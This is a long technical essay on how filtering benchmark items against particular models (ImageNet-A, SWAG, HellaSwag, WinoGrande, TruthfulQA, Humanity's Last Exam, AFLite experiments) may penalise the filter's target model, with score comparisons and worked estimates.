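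In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023) point out that ImageNet's test images resemble the training data of a model trained on ImageNet more closely than that of a model trained on web images. If two such models tie on ImageNet, the web-trained model may well be better on most other photographs. Shi and colleagues therefore predicted accuracy on a shifted test set from several ordinary test sets at once, chosen to cover the training data of all the models compared. The surprisingly high effective robustness of CLIP-like models then shrank.

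For ImageNet-A, a fair comparison would test SigLIP-B/16 and ResNet-50 on unfiltered photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and DuckDuckGo, the sources of its candidate images. SigLIP-B/16 would not need a very large advantage there to explain its ImageNet-A score. Filtering with the two ResNet-50s left only 11% of the downloaded dragonfly images. If SigLIP-B/16 got 45% of those right and did no worse on the others, it would be about 5 points more accurate on the whole download. That is less than its lead on ImageNetV2, so a difference in general ability could explain the whole 45%. Whether it does is unknown, because no one has published both models' accuracies on the unfiltered download.

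ImageNet-A may be especially hard for models trained on ImageNet, whatever their architecture. Taori and colleagues' "specific class of models" could therefore mean models that share this training data. Convolutional networks and transformers trained only on ImageNet all scored below 30% in the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, while SigLIP-B/16, a small transformer trained on web images, reached 45% without being any better on ImageNet. But SigLIP-B/16 also differs from the ImageNet-trained DeiT-base in how it was trained, so the comparison can't prove that the data made the difference.

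More data alone does not seem to be enough. Taori and colleagues removed up to 31 of every 32 training images from ImageNet, which lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 unchanged. Reducing the number of classes had the same result. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness, at −0.23 points. The researchers suggested that the variety or quality of the labels might matter more than the number of images, and captions from the web are more varied than ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

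### Gains between models that were never the target

SigLIP-B/16 scores 45.1% on ImageNet-A and PE-core G scores 92.6%, a gap that accounts for more than half of the total rise. The benchmark's builders used neither model for filtering, and both are vision transformers trained on captioned web images, so becoming exempt from the filter can't explain this part of the rise. Bolya and colleagues also report both models' scores on ObjectNet, an unfiltered set of photographs with rotated objects and unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

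| Test set | SigLIP-B/16 | PE-core G | Share of errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | 39% |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.5% | 80.2% | 35% |
| ObjectNet | 70.7% | 88.2% | 60% |
| ImageNet-A | 45.1% | 92.6% | 87% |

The share of errors removed is a fairer measure than the gain in points, because SigLIP-B/16 had much more room to improve on ImageNet-A. If errors were nested, this share would be the same on a filtered set as on its pool for any two models better than the target. PE-core G would then make 87% fewer errors than SigLIP-B/16 on the original download.

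This is more than on any of the three unfiltered sets, but the ObjectNet results make it less surprising. The newer model also removed a far larger share of the errors on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, even though ObjectNet was not filtered. Progress on ImageNet probably looks slower than it is, because some of its labels are wrong and many of its classes are hard to tell apart. ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, and models choose among fewer labels.

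The remaining gap, between 60% and 87%, could mean that the newer models are especially good at handling what makes ImageNet-A's images difficult, or that they were trained on more images like them. Higher resolution may be one advantage, since objects in difficult photographs are often small. When EVA-18B, a very large image-and-text model, receives images 336 pixels wide instead of 224, its score rises by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and 1.4 on ObjectNet, but only 0.1 on ImageNet. SigLIP-B/16 was tested on images at 224 pixels, and PE-core G at 448.

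Models with very similar scores on other benchmarks can score very differently on ImageNet-A. Bolya and colleagues report 78.2% on ImageNet for SigLIP 2-B/16 and 78.4% for the smallest Perception Encoder. SigLIP 2-B/16 scores 1.7 points higher on ObjectNet, but the Perception Encoder scores 7.4 points higher on ImageNet-A.

The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives another example. Seed1.5-VL answers questions about images and video, and its Seed-ViT component processes the pictures. Before joining Seed-ViT to the language model, the developers compared it with DFN-5B-CLIP-H, another image-and-text model. Seed-ViT scored 0.7 points lower on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but 1.2 points higher on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-A it scored 85.5%, against 79.6% for DFN-5B-CLIP-H. The developers took the ObjectNet and ImageNet-A results as a sign of greater robustness to real-world variation. That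 may be right, but Seed-ViT's lead on ObjectNet, which is unfiltered, is only about a fifth of its lead on ImageNet-A.

Models that were not used for the filtering differ from one another by 6 or 7 points on ImageNet-A, which is as large as the whole target penalty among ImageNet-trained models. A lead of this size is therefore not evidence that the filter put any model at a disadvantage.

The top scores have changed little for some years. CoCa, a Google model, scored 90.2% in 2022, and PE-core G scored 92.6% three years later. Both are at or above the estimated human accuracy. ImageNet-A is therefore no longer very useful for comparing the best models, and most of the evidence it can provide about filtering has to come from models with intermediate scores.

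### Similarity between training and test images

A model trained on billions of web pictures may do well on ImageNet-A because it has seen many pictures similar to the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes a direct way to study this. The researchers removed duplicates from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, which left about 200 million. They used a CLIP model to measure how similar each remaining image was to the images in a test set. They then made smaller training sets by removing either the most similar or the least similar images, and trained a new CLIP model on each set.

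Removing the training images most similar to a test set lowered accuracy more than removing dissimilar or random ones. The test sets were ImageNet's validation set and ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. The effect was larger for CLIP than for a ResNet-18 trained on similarly reduced versions of ImageNet.

Similar training images do help, and the web contains many of them, but this does not establish that they account for most of CLIP's lead over ImageNet-trained models. Removing the training images that most resemble a set of drawings also removes most of the examples from which a model could learn how drawings depict objects. Lower accuracy afterwards could therefore mean that the model had relied on near-copies of the test images, or that it lacked the examples it needed to learn a general skill. To tell these apart for ImageNet-A, one could remove only near-copies of its photographs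 from the training data and keep other pictures that show the same classes in unusual settings.

Bolya and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence that near-copies are not the only cause. After training the largest Perception Encoder on still images, they trained it further on 22 million videos with computer-written captions, using eight frames from each. Its score rose from 91.2% to 92.6% on ImageNet-A and from 87.1% to 88.2% on ObjectNet, while its scores on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 barely changed. Video frames are unlikely to be copies of photographs on Flickr or iNaturalist, but they often show objects from odd angles or partly hidden, which could help on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The gain removed about 16% of the remaining errors on ImageNet-A, so training on different material can still help when the score is already high.

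In an earlier experiment with fewer videos, the gains were 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, 1.1 on ObjectNet and 0.3 to 0.5 on the other two sets. The similar gains on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet suggest that the video training improved a general ability to recognise objects in difficult views, rather than only teaching the model something about ImageNet-A's particular photographs.

Benchmarks can also influence a model without being in its training data. Developers who include ImageNet-A among the tests they use to compare versions of a model will tend to keep choices that raise its score. Bolya and colleagues, for example, tracked ImageNet-A scores while varying the amount of video data. They also suspect that JFT-3B, a private Google collection of labelled images behind some of the strongest earlier models, "is likely tuned for ImageNet". A search for duplicates would not detect either kind of influence,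 because neither requires training on test images.

### How far errors would have to differ

If similarity and greater ability don't explain all of SigLIP-B/16's lead, the rest must come from SigLIP-B/16 and ResNet-50 making different errors. Vision researchers call the overlap between two models' errors their error consistency, and usually measure it with Cohen's kappa. This compares how often the models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were independent. A kappa of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

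For two models with the same accuracy p on the pool, kappa directly determines the target penalty under a plain filter. Let D be the share of the pool that the target gets wrong and the other model gets right. Equal accuracy means that the reverse happens equally often, so the models disagree on a share 2D of the pool. With independent errors they would disagree on 2p(1 − p). Kappa is one minus the ratio of these two shares, or 1 − D / (p(1 − p)). The other model's score on the filtered set is D / (1 − p), which gives:

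accuracy of the other model on the filtered set = p × (1 − kappa)

The ImageNet models that Mania and Sra compared had high error consistency, as measured by kappa. For two models with 76% accuracy, a dominance probability of 5% corresponds to a kappa of 0.73, and their upper limit of 9% corresponds to 0.51. For SigLIP-B/16 to score 45% on ImageNet-A without being better than ResNet-50 on the pool, kappa would have to be around 0.4 if both had 76% accuracy there, or 0.5 if both had 89%. This calculation treats ImageNet-A as the result of a plain filter, which it is not. The two models' errors would have to overlap about as little as those of the least similar ImageNet models, or less. That is plausible for models trained so differently, but the ImageNet-A scores cannot establish it.

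The filter kept 8,925 of the 81,413 dragonfly images, all of which ResNet-50 had misclassified. If SigLIP-B/16 did as well on these as on ImageNet-A, it would get about 4,025 right and 4,900 wrong. If those 4,900 are its only errors in the whole download, its accuracy is 94%, against 89% for ResNet-50, and its higher score comes entirely from greater ability, whether or not exposure to similar pictures produced that ability. If it also fails on 4,025 images that ResNet-50 can recognise, the two models are equally accurate, and SigLIP-B/16's entire score comes from the filter's use of ResNet-50's errors instead of its own.

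SigLIP-B/16 has the same score in both cases on the images the filter kept. The cases differ on the 72,488 images the filter removed. If someone filtered the full download again, this time keeping only the images SigLIP-B/16 got wrong, ResNet-50 would score 0% on the new set in the first case and 45% in the second.

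## Score histories of filtered language benchmarks

Language benchmarks provide some of the evidence missing for ImageNet-A. Nobody has published how later models do on the photographs that ImageNet-A's filter removed, but almost half of TruthfulQA's questions were not filtered, and HellaSwag's developers filtered the same kind of text with models of different strength.

### How SWAG's builders selected wrong endings

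*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) is a test of commonsense inference built from pairs of consecutive video captions. A model reads one caption and the first words of the next, then picks the most likely continuation from four endings. In one question, a woman on stage sits down at a piano. The right ending is that she nervously puts her fingers on the keys, and one wrong ending is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

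The right ending usually comes from the real caption. A small language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings per question, and the filter chose among them. In each round, the builders trained a classifier on part of the questions to tell real endings from machine-written ones. They then ran it on the other questions and replaced wrong endings it identified as machine-written with others it mistook for real. After many rounds, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the questions and threw out wrong endings that were gibberish or better than the real one.

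SWAG's filter mostly kept the questions and made each one harder, whereas ImageNet-A's discarded whole photographs. SWAG's builders also trained a new classifier in every round, so the surviving wrong endings fool a whole type of classifier, even one trained on similar questions. Such a classifier can still score about 25% by guessing, rather than zero. However, one language model wrote all the wrong endings, so a model that learns to recognise their style can find the right ending without understanding the scene.

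SWAG's filter combined four deliberately shallow classifiers, which used features such as sentence length and word choice. Similar programs did very badly on the finished test. fastText, which treats a text roughly as a bag of short word sequences, scored 29%. It had scored 67% on SNLI, an older, unfiltered inference test with a baseline of 34%. The best model on SWAG, which used word representations from the language model ELMo, scored 59.2%. A human expert scored 85%, and five crowd workers voting together scored 88%.

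A network with ELMo scored about 43% when it saw only the four endings, without any description of the scene. Guessing would score 25%, so this result already suggested that the filter had missed some clues in the endings. Two months later, BERT reached 86% on the full task.

### Why BERT did so well on SWAG

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) examined why BERT did so well on SWAG. BERT still scored 74.8% without the context, and 60.4% when the words within each ending were also shuffled. Even the lower score beat the best earlier model's score on the full text. BERT needed only 64 training questions to outscore that earlier model, but more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. It apparently used SWAG's large training set to learn what machine-written endings look like.

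HellaSwag ran the filter again with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the classifier. BERT-Large's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings written by SWAG's small language model, because they differed too much from human ones. With endings written by GPT-1, its accuracy fell below 30%.

This gives a rough estimate of what BERT gained from not being SWAG's target. It scored 87% on SWAG as published and would have scored about 75% on a version filtered against it, so the exemption was worth around 12 points. Most of its lead over chance came from patterns that no choice among the available endings could have removed. (The new run covered only one of SWAG's two caption collections and had no human check, so the figure could be well off.)

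SWAG fits Taori and colleagues' description of a test that is hard only for a specific class of models, but this is due more to the language model that generated its wrong endings than to the choice of model to filter against. ImageNet-A doesn't have this problem because people took all its photographs. It also has no training set from which a model could learn its peculiarities.

### HellaSwag and the strength of the filter

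For the new test, GPT-1 generated the wrong endings and BERT-Large filtered them. The questions came from video captions and from articles on the how-to site WikiHow, and the WikiHow endings were two sentences long. On the 70,000 questions, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. The ELMo model that had led on SWAG dropped to 33.3%.

Although HellaSwag was filtered against BERT-Large, that model still scored highest, ahead of GPT-1 (41.7%) and BERT-Base (40.5%), which is about the size of GPT-1. Zellers and colleagues took this as a sign that filtering against BERT had made the test hard for every other model too.

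That is evidence of transfer, but it doesn't rule out a target penalty, because none of the other models was as strong as BERT-Large. The human check also undid part of the filtering. Before the check, BERT-Large scored 25.5% on the video captions, almost at chance, but people scored only 60% because many of the "wrong" endings were sensible. Workers replaced those endings, and the builders kept the questions people agreed on most. People then scored 94% and BERT-Large 52%.

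In the most useful experiment, Zellers and colleagues rebuilt the WikiHow part with several filtering models, skipped the human check, and tested BERT-Large on each version. Without filtering, BERT-Large scored between 70% and 90%, depending on the length of the endings. Filtering with the shallow classifiers from SWAG lowered its score only a little. Filtering with BERT-Base, which has a third as many parameters, lowered it to 63%, and filtering with BERT-Large itself lowered it to about 41%.

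BERT-Large's score differed by 22 points depending on which of two related models was used as the filter. Part of this difference arises because one version was filtered against BERT-Large itself. The rest arises because a stronger filter finds wrong endings that are harder for any model to rule out. Separating the two effects would require testing a model from another family, about as good as BERT-Large, on both versions.

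Zellers and colleagues concluded that a stronger model would not be enough to solve the task. Extrapolating from the computing power used for existing models, they estimated that reaching human-level accuracy without better algorithms would take a billion hours of training on a single graphics card. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 95.3% with ten worked examples in the prompt, according to OpenAI's technical report, 48 points more than BERT-Large. Even if all 22 points in the filter experiment had been a target penalty, more than half of this gain would still need another explanation, such as greater ability or exposure to the questions, which had been public since 2019.

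### WinoGrande

The questions in WinoGrande follow an older design in which one word decides what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. For *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to write 77,000 such questions, and other workers approved 53,000. The researchers trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of these and used AFLite to filter the other 47,000 based on RoBERTa's internal features. This left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the 47,000.

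The tone of many removed questions gave away the answer. In one, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A model can link the positive word "exciting" to the balls because the monkey loves them, without reasoning about monkeys or toys.

RoBERTa was nevertheless among the best models on the finished test. The top scores rose from 59.4% with 800 training questions to 79.1% with about 41,000. People scored 94%, and guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa can adjust its features when it trains on the task, while AFLite's simple classifiers can only use those features unchanged. The builders also added about 31,000 of the removed questions back to the training set.

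In the same OpenAI report, GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande with five examples in the prompt. It was neither the filter's target nor a close relative, yet it scored only about 8 points above the best result of 2019. If GPT-4 is at least as good at this task as RoBERTa, the target penalty is at most about 8 points. That assumption is a little shaky because RoBERTa had tens of thousands of training questions and GPT-4 had five. Still, WinoGrande is a clear case of a filtered benchmark on which a far more capable model that the filter did not target failed to pull far ahead.

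### A control inside TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* from 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, with 175 billion parameters, each question in a first batch several times. They dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. After seeing which questions it got wrong, they wrote another 380 without testing them on it.

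They rated each answer's truth between 0 and 1 and published average scores for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones. The scores on the filtered questions follow from these two by arithmetic:

| Model | Unfiltered questions | Filtered questions | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 175B, standard prompt (the target) | 28.4% | 14.4% | 14.0 |
| GPT-3 175B, empty prompt | 31.5% | 24.0% | 7.5 |
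| GPT-3 175B, prompt asking for truthful answers | 59.5% | 57.8% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 25.8% | 21.7% | 4.1 |
| GPT-3 350M | 37.8% | 28.8% | 9.0 |
| GPT-J 6B | 28.7% | 23.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 29.8% | 28.9% | 0.9 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 37.5% | 39.6% | −2.1 |

GPT-J is a much smaller model with similar training data. It ties with the target on the unfiltered questions but leads by 9 points on the filtered ones. This comparison is close to ideal for measuring a target penalty, since the two models are equally accurate on the unfiltered questions and the same writers wrote both sets. Lin and colleagues also tested 12 other non-target models. Across these and GPT-J, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered halves averages 2.5 points and never exceeds 9, compared with 14 for the target. Together, these comparisons put the penalty at 9 to 12 points, but with only about 400 questions in each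 half, the estimate could easily be off by four points.

The true penalty may be larger, because the unfiltered questions are probably also biased toward GPT-3's weaknesses. Their writers had just spent a long time learning what the model gets wrong.

The penalty also depends on the prompt. The filter used GPT-3 with one standard prompt, a short series of trivia questions and answers. With an empty prompt, the same model scored 3 points higher on the unfiltered questions and almost 10 points higher on the filtered ones. Changing the prompt can therefore remove much of the target model's disadvantage without changing its weights, which makes it harder to say which later models are exempt from the penalty.

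The filter affected one of the benchmark's best-known findings, that larger models are less truthful. GPT-3's score falls from 23.6% at 6.7 billion parameters to 20.9% at 175 billion on the full set of questions, but rises from 25.8% to 28.4% on the unfiltered questions, so the filter may have caused the last step of the decline. It does not explain the broader trend, because the scores of GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were not used in the filtering, fall from 38.4% at the smallest size to 28.7% at the largest on the unfiltered questions.

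Since the filtered questions make up just over half of the benchmark, a penalty of 9 to 12 points there adds only 5 or 6 points to an exempt model's overall score. A prompt that asked for truthful answers made a much larger difference, raising GPT-3 from 20.9% to 58.6% overall, although many of the new answers were variants of "no comment", which the benchmark counts as true. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, did better than the other models that outside researchers tested soon after the benchmark's release. Lin and colleagues report only combined results for these newer models, so their figures don't show whether the gap between the filtered and unfiltered questions closed. The comparison would be easy to repeat with a current model.

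### Humanity's Last Exam and a panel of targets

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, on subjects from category theory to hummingbird anatomy. Before experts reviewed a question, several leading language models had to fail it. On multiple-choice questions, the models together had to do worse than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter.

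Filtering against a panel of models should reduce the target penalty, because a question that only one model gets wrong is removed. In the earlier example with 900 easy and 100 hard items, an equally accurate outsider scored 32% after filtering on one model. If an item is kept only when four such models all fail it, almost no easy items and about 45 hard ones remain, and the outsider scores 18%. This example assumes that the models fail independently. Real models fail less independently because companies share training data and methods, but a panel should still reduce the penalty.

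On the other hand, contributors could see which questions the models failed, and the organisers gave them a reason to look for more by offering $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to adjust the question, for instance by adding answer choices. This is model-in-the-loop collection, so the questions may be more specific to the panel of models.

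In the first tests, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 8.0%. Guessing explains a good part of these scores. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so a program that guessed on those and left the rest blank could get up to 4.8% on average. Phan and colleagues warned against reading much into small changes near zero, since the models' answers vary from one run to the next. They chose not to remove questions that a model occasionally gets right.

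On the questions without images, o3-mini scored 13.4% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5%. Both models came out in January 2025, probably too late to have been on the panel. If the questions had mainly exploited weaknesses of the panel, models outside it should have scored much higher. o3-mini is closely related to o1 and may share some of its weaknesses, but DeepSeek-R1 comes from a different company and scored no higher than o1 had on the full set.

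Scores rose another 48 points after o3-mini. *ReThinker* (2026) reports about 25.4% for Grok-4, which xAI released in mid-2025, and by September 2026 the best text-only score was 61.4%. o3-mini and the later models were all too new for the panel, so exemption from the filter can't explain this rise. Exposure to the questions could still explain part of it, because they have been public since early 2025. The organisers kept a private set of questions to check for this, since a model that had memorised public answers should do clearly worse on the private set.

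### SimpleQA and BIG-Bench Extra Hard

SimpleQA tests whether a model knows short facts. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gathered its questions adversarially against the answers of a single model, GPT-4. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored under 40%. GPT-4o is related to GPT-4, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a rival company, so the questions were also hard for a model outside GPT-4's family.

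Scores on SimpleQA have also risen fairly slowly. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) introduced a cleaned version with 1,000 questions, on which the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 55.6. F1 combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share it answers correctly among those it attempts, and it can't be lower than the first of these. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore answered at most 56% of the questions correctly, almost a year after the original test appeared. The slow rise may be due to the subject matter, since a fact that appears on very few web pages is hard for every model that learned from the web, and so most of its difficulty is shared across models.

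In the same comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5, which came from the company whose model the benchmark had been filtered against. The two models differ in so many ways that this ranking is no real evidence that the filtering put GPT-5 at a disadvantage.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces each reasoning task in an older set, BIG-Bench Hard, with a harder one. By the end of 2023, the best models scored about the same on the older set, with 83.6% for Gemini Ultra and 83.1% for GPT-4 in Google's report *Gemini* (2023). *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on both versions and found almost every new task harder for the model. The exception was a task about what a pronoun refers to. On the old version, Gemini 2.0 Flash often answered that the sentence was ambiguous, sometimes with good reason, and a small change to the instructions led it to the expected answer in several cases.

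Results for one model show that the tasks became harder for that model. Finding a target penalty would require two models that tie on the old tasks, as Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 did, with only one of them involved in writing the new ones.

### A hard benchmark that no model filtered

If scores on filtered benchmarks rise mainly because the filter did not target later models, scores on equally hard benchmarks without such a filter should rise more slowly. GPQA Diamond is a good candidate for this comparison because people, rather than a model, selected its 198 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), two independent experts both had to answer a question correctly, and most of the skilled non-experts had to get it wrong. On the larger set that GPQA Diamond comes from, non-experts scored only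 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with free use of the web.

GPQA's questions were selected without using a model. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared in late 2023, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In September 2024 OpenAI reported about 77% for o1, a gain of 38 points in ten months. Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* took about 20 months to rise from 8% to 61%. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* cites GPQA as a benchmark on which models went from very low to very high scores in a short time.

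GPQA and *Humanity's Last Exam* are only loosely comparable, since *Humanity's Last Exam* covers far more subjects and most of its questions offer no answer choices. GPQA scores also started closer to the middle of the scale, where scores usually move fastest. But scores can clearly rise steeply without filtering against a model, so rapid gains on SWAG, HellaSwag or *Humanity's Last Exam* are poor evidence that their filters caused them. TruthfulQA's estimate of 9 to 12 points is better evidence, because it comes from testing models on filtered and unfiltered questions by the same writers.

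## Experiments that change the model used for filtering

Several research teams have filtered the same items against different models and compared how models score on each version. If filtering selects items that are hard for every model, the models should rank in much the same order on each version. If it selects items that are hard for the model used for filtering, each model should do worst, relative to the others, on the version filtered against it. Zellers and colleagues tried this on a small scale with HellaSwag, and BERT-Large's scores differed by 22 points between versions filtered against two different models. Larger experiments have mostly used AFLite, which can filter any labelled dataset automatically.

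### How AFLite works

Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced AFLite with WinoGrande. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, later worked out its theory and applied it to other datasets. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the target model on a small part of the data, then set that part aside.
2. Run the target on every other item and record its features, the numbers that its last internal layer produces. The target has no further role.
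3. Split the remaining items at random into two parts. Train a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted features, on one part and let it predict the labels of the other. Do this many times with new splits, usually 64.
4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, but none that scores below 0.75.
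6. Go back to step 3 with the items that are left. Stop when too few items reach 0.75, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

WinoGrande's filtering removed at most 500 questions per round, so cutting 47,000 questions to 12,282 must have taken about 70 rounds and well over 4,000 classifiers.

Le Bras and colleagues wanted to find the subset, of at least a given size, on which simple classifiers using the target's features would have the lowest expected accuracy. Checking every subset would take far too long, so AFLite removes the most predictable items first. This is a reasonable shortcut because the expected accuracy on a subset equals the average predictability score of its items. The scores change as items are removed, because the classifiers then learn from a different mix, so AFLite recalculates them in every round. Repeating the filtering produced a harder version of the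 inference test SNLI. RoBERTa scored 62.6% after the full procedure, compared with 72.1% on a set of the same size filtered in a single pass with a single model.

AFLite uses the target only for its features. An item can stay in the dataset even if the fully trained target answers it correctly, so the target does not automatically score zero, as it does when a builder keeps only the items the target gets wrong. This should make the target penalty smaller.

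Le Bras and colleagues also tried AFLite on artificial data, where they knew in advance what each model could do. The data were points in concentric rings, which a linear classifier cannot tell apart. For three quarters of the points, they added features that revealed the answer. With the rings furthest apart, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance, while a more flexible classifier that could separate the rings fell from 97.0% to 90.7%. The filter worked as intended here, because it removed the shortcut and only slightly lowered the accuracy of the model that could do the task. On real data, the same pair of scores would be ambiguous, because the second model might understand the task better or might just have different weaknesses.

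### Three targets on the same sentence pairs

Each SNLI item consists of two sentences, and a model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Le Bras and colleagues made three filtered versions of the dataset, each using features from a different model: ESIM (a 2016 inference network, which they combined with older word vectors), BERT, and RoBERTa. They trained new models on each filtered training set and tested them on the matching filtered test set. Because filtering also shrinks the training set, the fairest baseline is a model trained on a random 92,000 of the original 550,000 training items.

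| Model tested | Random subset, no filter | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESIM with ELMo | 86.0% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |

Every model's score falls as the model used for filtering gets stronger. Even filtering against ESIM, a much weaker model than RoBERTa, lowers RoBERTa's score by more than 9 points, so many of the items selected using a weak model are also hard for stronger ones.

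The evidence for a penalty is less clear. RoBERTa leads BERT by 9.6 points on the set filtered with BERT, but by only 5.6 on the set filtered with RoBERTa. If nothing else had changed, the two models' penalties would add up to 4 points. But BERT's lead over ESIM with ELMo also shrinks between those two sets, from 7.6 points to 5.1, even though only the first was filtered with BERT. Perhaps filtering with a stronger model narrows the gaps between all models, or filtering with RoBERTa also penalizes BERT because RoBERTa is an improved version of it. Three models, two of them closely related, are too few to decide between these explanations.

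On QNLI, where a model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, RoBERTa led BERT by 1.7 points before filtering and by 14.2 points after, even though the filtering used RoBERTa's own features.

### ImageNet filtered with a newer network

For ImageNet, Le Bras and colleagues took features from EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network from 2019. They trained it on a fifth of the training images, filtered the others until 40% of ImageNet remained, and filtered the validation set as well. The surviving pictures were more varied than the ones AFLite removed. Among the monarch butterflies, for example, it kept a cocoon. Again they trained every model anew:

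| Model | All training images, ordinary test | Random 40%, ordinary test | Filtered 40%, filtered test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 50.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 75.1% | 57.3% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% | 78.6% | 62.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (the target) | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.4% | 65.9% | 46.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.1% | 70.1% | 52.2% |
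| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% |

EfficientNet-B7 drops from 84.4% to 63.5% and still scores highest. About 6 of those 21 points come from having fewer training images, since it scores 78.8% when trained on a random 40% of them. The remaining loss of 15 points is the smallest among the eight models.

Models of similar accuracy make a better comparison. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest model in the target's family, and ResNet-50 are less than a point apart in the middle column, and filtering lowers B0's accuracy by only 0.6 points more than ResNet-50's. EfficientNet-B3 leads ResNet-152 by 4.1 points before filtering and by 4.0 after it. If filtering lowers EfficientNets' accuracy more because they belong to the target's family, the extra drop is well under a point here.

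That is much less than the two to six points among ImageNet-trained models on ImageNet-A, and the milder filter probably explains most of the difference. It kept 40% of ImageNet, whereas the two ResNet-50s kept only 11% of the dragonfly images. Training on the filtered images may also have corrected some of the weaknesses in the EfficientNets that the filter had selected for.

Taori and colleagues asked what would happen to later models if someone ran AFLite with a ResNet-50. The ImageNet experiment does the reverse, filtering against the newer, stronger network and testing older ones. The ESIM column for SNLI is closer to their question because it shows results for an old target model and two later ones. RoBERTa leads ESIM by 17.4 points there, compared with 2.3 on unfiltered items, so a gap opens, as on ImageNet-A. But RoBERTa also leads by 10.7 points on the set filtered with its own features,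 so most of the gap appears even when the filtering puts the later model at a disadvantage.

Le Bras and colleagues also tested some of their networks on ImageNet-A. An EfficientNet-B7 trained on the filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4%, and one trained on a random 40% scored 8.5%. Training on images that are hard for EfficientNet features thus helped slightly more with ResNet-50's failures than training on random images did. The amount of data mattered far more, since training on all of ImageNet gave 20.6%.

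### Eighteen targets, with only the test data filtered

In those experiments, the training items changed along with the test items, so a score depended partly on what a model could learn from the filtered data. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by filtering only the test data. It used 18 pretrained language models, from a small MiniBERTa trained on about a million words to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa, one of BERT's successors.

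They chose four datasets that nobody had filtered against a model before: SNLI, MNLI, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. MNLI is an inference test like SNLI, with sentences from a wider range of sources. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense, the first about short texts and the second about social situations.

Phang and colleagues used each of the 18 models in two ways. To make a model the target of filtering, they briefly fine-tuned it on a tenth of the training items (5,000 items for the commonsense tests) and then used its features in AFLite. They trained AFLite's linear classifiers only on training items, and each round removed every test item that at least 75% of the classifiers predicted correctly. To evaluate a model, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the same pretrained model on the full, unfiltered training set and then tested it on every version of the test. They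 averaged their results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

Filtering with stronger models again lowered all scores. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with DeBERTa v3 Large, the strongest of the 18, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Scores on the commonsense tests fell less, and most models stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suspect that these tests were already harder for the models, so the simple classifiers had fewer easy items to find.

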